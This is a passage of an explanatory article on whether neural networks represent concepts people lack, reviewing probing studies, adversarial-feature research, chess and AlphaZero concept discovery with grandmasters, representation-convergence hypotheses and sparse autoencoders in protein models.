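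The proof goes back to the mathematician Georg Cantor. Let $d_1, d_2, d_3, \ldots$ be the descriptions on the list, and let $z_1, z_2, z_3, \ldots$ be distinct states, one for each description. Let $S$ be the set of every $z_n$ that is not in the set $d_n$ describes. Then $S$ differs from the first described set on $z_1$, from the second on $z_2$, and so on, so no description on the list fits $S$.

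This shows that undescribed sets exist, but not that a network uses any of them. If a thermometer's reading can take any value within a range, there are also more sets of readings than descriptions, but that doesn't mean the thermometer has alien concepts. Pierucci and colleagues accept this limitation and say that only experiments can show which sets a trained model uses.

A real network also has finitely many states, because computers store activations with limited precision. A list of 4,000 activations at 16 bits each can take at most $2^{64{,}000}$ values. A network with $N$ states has $2^N$ sets of states, and anyone could in principle describe a set by listing its members. Most of those lists would be impossibly long, so for real networks Pierucci and colleagues base their argument on the length of descriptions instead of their number.

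But the units researchers study are not typical sets. The network's weights describe every neuron exactly, and together with the autoencoder's weights they also describe every latent. For a model with a billion 16-bit weights, the description is a 2-gigabyte file. The open question is whether each unit also has a description short enough for a person to use to predict its activity. Counting the possible sets cannot answer this, because the answer depends on which sets training produces.

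Pierucci and colleagues also cite theorems showing that large enough networks can approximate almost any continuous function. So a network's design does not restrict it to human concepts, though it may never learn any others.

### Do researchers find human concepts because they look for them?

Networks could organise information in a vast number of ways, yet interpretability research keeps finding familiar concepts. Pierucci and colleagues call this a Fermi paradox, after Enrico Fermi's question about why nobody has seen any aliens. They suggest that the methods are responsible. Many studies use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a labelled property from a network's activations. Like TCAV, a probe can test only for concepts that someone already has. Thousands of successful probes would show that models represent many human concepts, but not what else they represent.

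Unsupervised methods only partly avoid this bias, because researchers tend to report the latents that have clear labels. People's expectations also affect the labels. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* argues that people are prone to see human concepts in the synthetic images that maximise a unit's activation, because these images can be interpreted in many ways.

The paradox is also less striking than it sounds, because only the units that researchers have explained look familiar. OpenAI's 2023 project produced no good explanation for most of GPT-2's neurons, and Sun and colleagues could not explain many of their dense latents. The unexplained units could include many alien concepts, or just noise and mixtures.

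When researchers have worked out what puzzling units do, the answers have been ordinary, such as Chinese characters or the distance from the start of a sentence. But ordinary units are also the easiest to explain. Suppose that 100 puzzling units include 90 ordinary ones and 10 alien ones, and that researchers can explain half of the ordinary ones and none of the alien ones. They will report 45 ordinary units and no alien ones, which is also what they would report if the 10 alien units did not exist.

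The bias therefore weakens the case that networks lack alien concepts, but it gives no reason to think they have them. To find such a reason, researchers need cases where a network demonstrably uses something that people do not.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Adversarial examples are one such case. These are inputs altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. In a well-known example, a change too faint to see makes an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the faint changes often contain real patterns that help the network classify ordinary pictures. Many researchers had seen such errors as a malfunction.

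They define a feature as a function $f$ that turns a picture $x$ into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0 .$$

It is also robust if this remains true after an adversary has made the most damaging small change $\delta$ to each picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\ y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0 .$$

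Suppose a useful feature has an average of 0.6. If the adversary can lower the average by only 0.2, the feature is robust. If the adversary can lower it by 0.9, the feature is useful but non-robust, because the average becomes −0.3 and the feature points to the wrong class.

To test whether non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues took pictures from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and picked a new class at random for each. If the new class for a picture of a dog was "cat", they altered the picture imperceptibly until a trained network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". To a person, the altered pictures look mislabelled. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels. It classified 63.3 percent of them correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

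In a harder version, the new class followed a fixed rule. For example, every dog was labeled a cat. The features people could see in the pictures now consistently indicated the wrong answer.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Part of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

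The altered dog pictures must have contained some pattern that real cat pictures also have, because the new network learned to recognise cats from them. Other networks pick up such patterns too. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, and the designs that learned best from the altered pictures were also the ones most easily fooled. Ilyas and colleagues think we should expect this from training that rewards only accuracy, because such training does not favour a tail over any other pattern that predicts the class equally well.

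This is good evidence that networks use patterns that people don't. But people can have a concept for a pattern they cannot see. For example, botanists describe the ultraviolet markings on many flowers, which are visible to bees but not to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) considers two reasons why people miss non-robust features: their eyesight may not be sharp enough, or they may be unable to grasp patterns spread over a whole image. Only the second reason would suggest an alien concept.

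Some of the patterns may be ordinary. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* gives the example of a texture typical of sweaters, which people ignore because they have easier clues. It speculates that people don't use most of the concepts that would be useful. That may be true, but people have many concepts that they don't use to recognise sweaters. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are entangled with visible features, while others respond to artefacts of the dataset. The first kind would be fragments of familiar concepts, and the second would resemble the watermarks that DORA found.

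Some adversarial examples may involve no pattern. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) divides adversarial examples into those that use features of the data and "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular network. Ilyas and colleagues also allow for such bugs.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, raise a different objection. They argue that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one kind of training. They tested robust and non-robust features with ordinary classifier training and with three methods that learn from unlabelled pictures, for example by filling in hidden patches or removing noise. On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79 percent of the accuracy that the same method achieves with ordinary pictures, under every method. Non-robust features kept only 31 percent under the method where they did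 worst.

The comparison somewhat favours that conclusion, because the features came from classifiers. A shortcut could still be an alien concept, but the result makes it less likely that these particular patterns matter in models with other kinds of training.

### Chess concepts that fade in deeper layers

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for divergence from human concepts inside a network that plays chess at grandmaster level. The network has 270 million parameters and 18 layers, and chooses moves without searching through possible continuations. They trained probes to recognise six concepts that chess players use, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (protected squares deep in the opponent's territory). For this they used positions from a collection of 1,500 that experts had labelled by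 strategic theme.

The probes were correct up to 85 percent of the time in the early layers. By layer 15, their accuracy was usually between 50 and 65 percent, which is close to chance if positions with and without the concept are equally common. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers, which contribute most to the network's strong play, drift towards alien representations.

The probes show that the six concepts become harder to read in later layers, but not what replaces them. The early layers are close to the input, which records the position of every piece. A probe could recognise a knight outpost from that record even if the network had no such concept. Running the same probes on the input would show how much of the 85 percent comes from the board itself. The later layers only need to support the choice of a move, so they may discard details of the position that no longer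 matter. If the remaining information is that a certain move wins the queen, any chess player would understand it.

A probe can also fail to find information that the network does contain. The simplest probes look for a single direction, so they would miss a concept stored in a more complicated form. A more flexible probe could find it, but needs more examples. Lomasov and colleagues tried a small neural network that reads the activations of all 79 tokens in a layer, or about 81,000 numbers for each position. It had access to all the information available to the simple probes, yet it scored lowest on all six concepts. Its scores on ordinary chess were between 57 and 67 percent, while the best simple probe scored between 77 and 86, probably because the small network had far too few positions to learn from. A low score can therefore reflect the probe rather than the chess network.

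Lomasov and colleagues also collected 240 positions from Chess960, a form of chess in which the pieces on the back row start in random places. When they trained the best probe on ordinary chess and tested it on these positions, its accuracy fell by 4 to 11 percentage points. They take this as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns, but the probe could equally be relying on them. If knight outposts in ordinary chess usually occur with certain pawn formations, a probe may learn to recognise the formations and then fail when they change.

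A more direct test for alien concepts would start from a unit in a deep layer rather than from a list of human concepts. Other researchers have taken this approach with AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself.

### Reasons to expect the same concepts

The alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that the structure of the world makes some concepts more natural than others. A litre of air contains more than $10^{22}$ molecules, but predicting whether a balloon will burst requires only a few quantities, such as pressure and temperature. Nearly all other details about the molecules make no difference at a distance. Any system that has to predict such things with limited resources, whether a person or a neural network, should therefore find the same summaries.

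The argument works best for things that matter to everyone. Whether a summary is good also depends on what a system can observe and what it has to predict. A program that trades shares within milliseconds may need a summary of the market that no human trader has ever had a use for.

The Platonic representation hypothesis makes a similar prediction about models. As Pierucci and colleagues describe it, Huh and colleagues proposed that models converge on a shared statistical picture of reality as they become more capable, even when they learn from different kinds of data. One way to test this is to give two models the same inputs and compare which inputs each model represents as similar.

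In 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić challenged this hypothesis. After adjusting similarity measures for model size, they found much weaker evidence of overall convergence, but models still agreed about which things are close neighbours. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. For example, two models might agree that a violin is most like a viola and a cello, but disagree about whether musical instruments are closer to furniture or to speech. If this is right, models may share many everyday concepts, which group similar things together, but organise them quite differently on a larger scale.

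Even if models agreed completely, people might not understand what they agree on. Pierucci and colleagues cite the Principal Odor Map, a model that arranges molecules by smell and also predicts how the receptors, brains and behaviour of distantly related animals respond to odours. This is impressive evidence of convergence. However, many positions on the map have no name in English, which has few words for smells. These positions are not necessarily alien, since people can smell most of these things, but the agreement between the model and the animals did not show how to describe them.

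Language models have a more specific reason to learn human concepts, because most of their training consists of predicting text that people wrote. A model that represents anger or legal liability will predict such text better than one that doesn't. But text also contains regularities that its writers never notice. For example, how often authors use words like "upon" and "while" can help identify them, though few people could describe their own habits. Representing such regularities can improve a model's predictions even if no one has a concept for them.

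Later training may also weaken the influence of human language. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which programs first learned to communicate in human language, then received rewards only for completing a task together. Their messages remained useful to each other but drifted from ordinary language. In work by Kottur and colleagues, programs developed their own code for communicating from scratch and did a shared task almost perfectly, but people found their messages hard to interpret.

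But an unfamiliar message can still have a familiar meaning. If two programs use "x7" for a red square, people only need to learn what "x7" means. Pierucci and colleagues expect that repeated training could also change the distinctions the programs make, because programs benefit from representing whatever helps them coordinate. This is plausible, but researchers would have to examine the programs' internal activity as well as their messages to confirm it.

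These considerations suggest that most of what a language model represents will overlap with human concepts, and that exceptions are most likely where human text gives the least guidance. Models that learn from self-play, molecular data or unfamiliar sensors are therefore better places to look for concepts that humans lack than a small model trained only on text.

### Do concepts become alien as ability grows?

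In 2019, Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, expected the answer to change as models improved. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub, 2019) describes his conjecture that very simple models are easy to understand, while somewhat larger ones are harder because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on confused approximations. As models approach human ability, their concepts would become clearer and more like human ones. Beyond that point, he expected their concepts to stay clear but become increasingly alien.

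Olah confirmed in a comment that the post was a fairly accurate account. Olah also speculated that AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go better than any person, probably has abstractions that human players lack but may be able to learn with effort. On this view, alien concepts are mostly ones that people have not learned yet. Olah expected later abstractions to be extremely useful to anyone who mastered them, but to take more and more work to understand.

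The main evidence in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* was that better image classifiers seemed to have clearer concepts, as when InceptionV1 proved easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, found this unconvincing in a later review, because nobody had shown how the networks construct these apparent concepts and because a concept can be simple without being easy to find. Neuroscientists, for example, still struggle to locate people's familiar concepts in the brain. Filan added that Go players had learned a lot from watching strong programs play but, as far as Filan knew, nothing new from looking inside them.

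The later experiments by Zimmermann and colleagues do not support the rising part of the curve, since people found newer image models no easier to understand than InceptionV1 (another name for GoogLeNet). More accurate classifiers scored lower, which is consistent with the final, alien part. But a low score could mean either that a unit represents a clear concept people lack or that it mixes several familiar ones, and Olah's conjecture depends on that difference.

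Some models have now gone well beyond what any person had achieved, at least in mathematics. Pierucci and colleagues note that in September 2026, OpenAI announced that a system of about ten thousand agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. It has to use definitions that mathematicians can read, so a superhuman result can be expressed in human terms, even if following it takes great effort. But the models may have found the proof using internal distinctions that don't appear in it.

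### Signs of a missing concept

If a model uses a concept that people lack, that concept may affect how the concepts people already have relate to each other. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, propose a way to detect this. They imagine someone who thinks the Earth is flat and locates things by their distances from the North and South Poles. This person lacks the concept of depth, so they expect one distance to rise whenever the other falls. But the Earth is a sphere, and a traveller who goes deeper underground gets closer to both poles at once.

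To find such cases, Parisini and colleagues compare the directions for two known concepts with a direction that a sparse autoencoder has found. They use a version of cosine similarity that gives more weight to differences that affect the model's answers on a particular task. Let $Z_{12}$ be the similarity between the two known concepts, and let $S_{1j}$ and $S_{2j}$ be their similarities to the unnamed direction $j$. The three directions are "frustrated" if

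$$\text{sign}(Z_{12}) \neq \text{sign}(S_{1j}\,S_{2j}).$$

In the example, the two distances oppose each other, so $Z_{12}$ is negative. Depth opposes both of them, with similarities of, say, −0.6 and −0.5. The product of these similarities is +0.3, which has the opposite sign to $Z_{12}$, so the amount of frustration is 0.3. Three quantities can all be negatively related to one another, but this pattern shows that the unnamed direction connects the known concepts in a way that their usual relationship would not suggest.

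The measure was higher for simulated data from a round Earth than from a flat one. Ordinary cosine similarity, which isn't weighted for the task, did not reliably distinguish the two. In other simulations, Parisini and colleagues made a hidden concept counteract the relationship between the known ones. A model limited to the known concepts became less accurate, but an unrestricted model did not. A drop in accuracy when a model is restricted to human concepts is therefore another possible sign that a concept is missing.

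They also tested the measure on real data. For detecting sarcasm in headlines, the known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the hidden one was how strong the sentiment was. For telling gulls from terns, the known concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the hidden one was a solid wing pattern. In both cases, frustration between the known concepts fell when the researchers added the hidden one to the model, though the effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.0488 in each).

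Every hidden concept in these tests had a human name, which the researchers had withheld. The experiments therefore show that the measure can detect when a list of concepts is incomplete, but not that any missing concept is alien. The measure can also miss a concept that is unrelated to the known ones. Still, researchers can use it to decide where to look first, because it indicates which familiar concepts a missing one would affect.

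### Are there separate concepts to find?

All of these arguments assume that a network contains separate concepts, each of which is either familiar or alien. Some interpretability researchers doubt this. Work on refusal shows that models represent some things as single directions, but it does not follow that they represent everything this way.

A traditional chess program compares two moves by examining millions of continuations and chooses the one that leads to better positions on average. The choice comes from the whole search, and no part of the program contains a reason such as "this move exposes the king". If a network works in a similar way, researchers could examine every unit without finding one that represents the reason for its choice. The choice might be hard to understand even though no alien concept produced it.

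Other units may make sense only as part of a procedure. Programs often use a counter to count how many times they have repeated a step. If a network has a similar unit, that unit will have a precise role but no consistent connection to the subject of the text. Its top-activating examples will look random, although anyone who understood the procedure would recognise the unit as a counter.

It may not be possible to say how many concepts a network has. Suppose a model uses six directions to represent three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn those six directions, while a larger one might learn nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, such as "red circle". If the number of units depends on the size of the autoencoder, the proportion that are alien does too.

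A familiar concept can also look strange when researchers examine only part of it. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues showing that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and use it for calculations that wrap around from one week to the next. Suppose that the seven days are evenly spaced and that a unit records only the horizontal position. Its values would be:

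| Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |

The unit is most active on Monday, less active on Tuesday and Sunday, at equal levels, and least active on Thursday and Friday. It would recur in other texts, and changing it would affect the model's answers about dates, but no ordinary word describes what it responds to. When researchers plot it against the vertical position, they see the days of the week in order.

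## Has anyone found such a concept in a model and taught it to experts?

In the closest attempt so far, researchers took concept vectors from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and used them to choose puzzles for four of the world's strongest players. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, the players did better on new puzzles for the same concepts. It is less certain that they had learned anything alien. Other researchers have searched scientific models for units from which biologists could learn something, and one search led to a possible new blood marker for Alzheimer's disease.

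### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. The search uses these outputs to explore continuations before choosing a move.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained probes to look for human concepts in the network, from having both bishops to the safety of the king. They also ran the same probes on the input and on an untrained network, as baselines that the chess transformer study lacked. Many concepts were hard to read from either baseline but easy to read from the trained network, so AlphaZero had learned to compute them without seeing a human game.

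Some disagreements with human concepts turned out to have ordinary explanations. One probe predicted the score that Stockfish, a conventional chess program, gives a position. Its most extreme errors included 12 positions that it rated much better for White than Stockfish did, and in all 12, White could take Black's queen. McGrath and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero's network already accounts for the next few captures, whereas Stockfish accounts for them only in its search.

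Probe accuracy usually stopped rising about halfway through the network, so the later layers were either selecting moves or computing something that wasn't on the researchers' list. McGrath and colleagues looked for other concepts without a list by using non-negative matrix factorisation, which rebuilds activations by adding together a limited number of recurring patterns. They could interpret some of these patterns, but most of those in the later layers remained unexplained.

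### Finding concept vectors without labels

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) set out to find concepts in those later layers and teach them to people. An earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes some of the steps in more detail.

The researchers started with 1,308 games that AlphaZero had played against itself and kept 3,974 positions in which the final program and a slightly weaker version from earlier in its training chose different best moves. These differences came from something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

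For each position, the search produces the line of play that AlphaZero chose and others that it rejected. Schut and colleagues compared the chosen line with lines that AlphaZero rated clearly worse or explored clearly less. They assumed that a concept explains the choice, and that this concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. If the plan is to increase something, such as the activity of the pieces, the value along that direction should be higher on the chosen line than on the worse one after every move. Let $\mathbf{z}_t^+$ and $\mathbf{z}_t^-$ be the activations after $t$ moves of the chosen and worse lines. The method looks for the vector $\mathbf{v}$ that solves

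$$\min \|\mathbf{v}\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^+ \geq \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^- \ \text{ for every } t \leq T .$$

Minimising the sum of the absolute weights favours vectors that use few neurons. If the plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Schut and colleagues also added worse lines that branch off later in the plan, because each extra comparison rules out more vectors that fit by chance.

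A vector of zeros satisfies every condition as written and has the smallest possible sum, so a working version needs a margin. Suppose the left side must exceed the right by at least 1, and a layer has three neurons. After one move, the activations on the chosen line differ from those on the worse line by (2, 1, −1), and after two moves by (2, −1, 1). The solution is (0.5, 0, 0), which gives weight only to the first neuron because it is the only one with a higher activation on the chosen line both times.

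Schut and colleagues checked the method on concepts that people already have. For strategic themes from a collection of chess puzzles, the inequalities held for 92 percent of new examples in the layer the researchers used most. Strengthening the vector for a theme also helped AlphaZero solve more puzzles on that theme. This is evidence that the method can find directions AlphaZero uses, but the experiment covered only themes with human names.

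To decide which layers to search, they ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network, then counted the independent directions that each set of activations spanned. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. In layer 23, the numbers were 6,771 and 6,544. The inputs spanned nearly the same number of directions, 728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for the human games. The extra directions in the activations from AlphaZero's games could reflect new ideas, but they could also reflect unusual positions.

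### Keeping the teachable and the new

Many of the resulting vectors represented familiar concepts or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They first tested whether each concept could help a weaker player, using earlier versions of AlphaZero as students. For each concept, they picked the latest version that agreed with the final program's best move in fewer than 20 percent of the test positions. They trained this student to match the final program's move probabilities on positions that exemplify the concept, then tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

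Students trained on a concept's positions learned to solve them faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of examples could bring a student to a level that AlphaZero had needed 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations to reach. But the students trained on a concept's positions also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did. The examples were evidently good training material in general, so a student's progress is not clear evidence that it learned one particular concept.

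The remaining vectors then had to pass a test of novelty. From each set of games, Schut and colleagues calculated the main directions in the activations, written $\mathbf{u}_i^h$ for human games and $\mathbf{u}_i^a$ for AlphaZero's. They then measured how well the first $k$ directions from each set could rebuild the concept vector:

$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta}\Big\|\mathbf{v}-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i\mathbf{u}_i^{h}\Big\|^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\|\mathbf{v}-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i\mathbf{u}_i^{a}\Big\|^2 .$$

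If the error is 0.30 with directions from human games and 0.25 with directions from AlphaZero's, the novelty is the difference, 0.05. They kept a concept only if its novelty was above zero for every $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1 percent of the concepts left after the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would survive the first filter and 17 or 18 would survive both.

A positive score is fairly weak evidence that people lack a concept. The vectors came from positions in AlphaZero's games, so the directions from those games have an advantage even if people already know the concept. Human players may also understand an idea that seldom appears in their games, for example because their opponents know how to prevent it.

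### Teaching the grandmasters

The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik, a former world champion, co-authored the 2022 study, so he already knew AlphaZero's play well. Each player studied three or four concepts without labels or descriptions, and no two players had the same set.

In the first phase, the players had two hours to solve four puzzles for each concept. They then spent an hour studying AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and had another two hours to solve four new puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues randomly divided the puzzles between the first and last phases. Counting the repeats in the middle phase, each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles.

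An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's written comments gave the wrong reasons for it.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The first four rows are the counts Schut and colleagues published in 2025, and the last row is their total. The 2023 version gave the fourth player's final score as 44 percent, which would be 7 of 16.

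### How strong is the evidence?

All four players improved, but each concept had only one student, who attempted about four puzzles before being taught and four after. A player who could solve a third of such puzzles and learned nothing would still have about a one in eight chance of solving at least two more the second time. The first grandmaster accounts for 5 of the 11 extra correct answers. Without that player, the combined score rises from 33 percent before teaching to 49 percent after.

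Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the standard error looks too small. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. Even the least varied set of changes that fits these results (five gains of two puzzles, three gains of one, three ties and two losses of one) gives a standard error of about 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, instead of 7. That is still decent evidence that scores rose, but much weaker.

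A larger problem is that the human study had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues compared their student networks with networks trained on random positions, but they compared each grandmaster only with his or her own earlier score. The grandmasters might have improved because an hour with AlphaZero's solutions prompted them to look for quiet, counterintuitive moves in any position, not because they learned the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that top players are less susceptible because they routinely look for such moves anyway. To test whether the concepts added anything, a second group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions and then attempted the same final puzzles.

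Scoring by agreement with AlphaZero is also a problem, because a position can have several good moves. Schut and colleagues did not require AlphaZero's move to be much better than the alternatives, since this would have excluded many strategic puzzles. In one puzzle, AlphaZero forced a draw, but a grandmaster objected that this was the wrong choice in practice, because Black could have played on at no risk and hoped for a mistake. In another, both players had many reasonable options, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that there was little to learn from it.

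Separately trained copies of AlphaZero can favor different moves. McGrath and colleagues examined four copies in a common opening where experts consider two replies about equally good. Before any search, two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90 percent, and the other two gave it less than 8 percent. A player who learns to choose the same moves as one copy may therefore be learning its arbitrary preferences as well as better chess. A fairer test would give credit for any move that a much longer search rates as equally good.

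The experiment is good evidence that the players became better at predicting AlphaZero's moves. It ended with the final set of puzzles, so it didn't measure how long the improvement lasted or whether the players did better in real games.

### Were the concepts alien?

In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural square immediately. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the protection around Black's king. In one continuation, this let White gain a lasting advantage by giving up the queen for two less valuable pieces, a sacrifice that would otherwise have lost.

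In a second puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero advanced a pawn near its own king. Players usually avoid this because it exposes the king, but here the advance opened the position when Black was badly placed to benefit. The grandmaster missed both ideas and solved none of the concept's four puzzles in the first phase, but solved two of four in the last phase.

Every step in these plans has an ordinary chess explanation. Schut and colleagues write that the concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that go against traditional principles. By the standard of the mermaid, which also combines familiar ideas, such combinations are not alien. Their category of "superhuman" knowledge is also broader than alien concepts, since it includes new ways of reasoning with what people already know.

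Much of the difference seems to be a difference in priorities. AlphaZero gave less weight to the number and value of its pieces, and more to space and activity. It was also quicker to switch from one side of the board to the other. Two doctors who know the same diseases can disagree about which to consider first, and neither needs a new concept to understand the other. The grandmasters' comments from the last phase fit this explanation. They often mentioned AlphaZero's move but played a different one, so in those cases they had noticed the idea but given it less weight. After seeing the solution to another puzzle, one grandmaster called it strong but "within [the] human perspective".

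A good objection to this reading is that, as Schut and colleagues point out, any description in words will make a concept sound familiar, because words come from ideas people already have. They also find it hard to say exactly what the puzzles for one concept have in common. Their best description of the bishop concept is that it uses tactics to exploit the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive goals. That describes many good chess moves, so it would not help much in predicting where the concept applies. If a label should allow such predictions, this one is probably inadequate.

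They tried to clarify what each new concept means by linking it to known concepts that tend to appear in the same positions. This concept had links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. But the network was dense, with 29 percent of all possible links present, so a few links reveal little about what makes the concept distinct.

Another experiment could help show whether the players learned more than the descriptions convey. One group of strong players would study only a careful description of a concept, and another would study only the puzzles and their solutions. If the second group did better on new puzzles, they must have learned something from the examples that the description left out. That result would be much better evidence than grandmasters' comments on individual moves, though it would not prove that the concept has no adequate description.

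On the present evidence, new combinations and priorities are the more likely explanation. Still, the study shows a way to teach something without first naming it. Schut and colleagues used examples, whereas other researchers have tried to invent new words for machine concepts.

### What it means to discover an unknown

Researchers can grade answers quickly in chess, but in other fields they have to check a discovery against measurements or existing knowledge. They most often use sparse autoencoders to make such discoveries.

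Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful for discovering unknown concepts. They accept that simpler methods often work better when researchers already know which concept they want. In a comparison on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers that used an autoencoder's latents did no better than those that used the model's activations. In another comparison, asking a model to mention a concept worked better than steering it with a latent. But the simpler methods need someone to specify the concept, whereas an autoencoder produces a list of candidates, from which researchers can pick the ones that predict whatever interests them.

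One project looked for reasons why some news headlines attract more readers than others. The researchers trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of headlines, selected latents that predicted how many people clicked, and had a language model describe those latents. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the other methods they tried, and people rated its hypotheses more helpful.

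Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" when the researcher doesn't know beforehand that it will answer the question. The researcher may still understand the concept well once it's found. For instance, someone who already understands surprise might discover that it makes people click on headlines. Finding such unknowns isn't evidence that models have alien concepts.

They also recommend a way to check a latent's description. A person or a language model marks which headlines fit the description, and the researchers test whether those headlines attract more clicks. If the description is wrong, the test will probably fail. It will also fail for a latent that predicts clicks well but has no good description. Researchers could instead test whether such a latent's activation predicts clicks on new headlines. This would confirm that the latent tracks something useful, but it wouldn't identify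 what the latent tracks.

### Unnamed latents in protein models

Protein language models are a promising place to look for unfamiliar concepts, because people have no natural intuition for long chains of amino acids. These models learn by predicting missing amino acids, much as ordinary language models predict words.

The share of latents with names in protein models depends heavily on the naming method. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses an autoencoder whose 16,384 latents all have biological descriptions from GPT-5. *RumiFold* (2026), a study of a model that predicts how proteins fold, used a stricter method, labelling a latent only if it matched annotations in Swiss-Prot, an expert-maintained database. Only 21.3 percent of the active latents passed in an autoencoder trained on a model from the same ESMC family. In an autoencoder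 trained on RumiFold, 13.7 percent passed, compared with 1.1 percent in an untrained one. The matches are therefore real, but most latents remain unnamed even though the annotations covered more than 9,000 concepts.

An unmatched latent could represent a biological pattern that nobody has catalogued, but it could also be noise, a fragment, or something familiar that the database leaves out. Hou, Liu and Shen (2025), in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, studied motifs, which are short patterns in a protein that do a particular job, such as binding to another molecule. Finding a motif by experiment is slow, and the main database for complex organisms lists only about 350, so many may be missing.

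Hou and colleagues trained an autoencoder with an extra loss term that encourages each latent to respond similarly to nearby amino acids. Of its 40,960 latents, 6,421 responded to coherent stretches of 5 to 30 amino acids, as a motif detector should. To check whether such latents can represent real motifs, they compared all the latents with 270 known motifs. For 114 of these motifs, at least one latent distinguished amino acids inside the motif from those outside it with a score above 0.9, where guessing would give 0.5. Only 146 latents accounted for these matches, so thousands of coherent latents have no counterpart among the known motifs. Some of these are near duplicates and others respond to simple repetitions, so the number of new motifs is probably much smaller.

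One latent can be partly named. It matched 17 motifs, all at the same end of the protein chain. "End of the chain" is a poor label because every protein has such an end, but the latent was active in only 39 percent of randomly chosen proteins. It was active in 96 percent of proteins with a known motif at that end. Some of the 39 percent may have undiscovered motifs, which biologists could test in the laboratory.

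Hou and colleagues also found a use for latents without naming them individually. They took laboratory measurements of how mutations affect the stability of 412 protein segments, and used a program to select the 1,404 latents that best predicted these measurements in 70 percent of the segments. On the remaining segments, which were not closely related to the others, the predictions had a median rank correlation of 0.61 with the measurements. Using all the latents had given 0.44 across the full set. The comparison with measurements from real proteins is a good outside check, but it applies to the 1,404 latents as a group, and stability is a familiar property. Hou and colleagues tested their designs for more stable proteins only on a computer.

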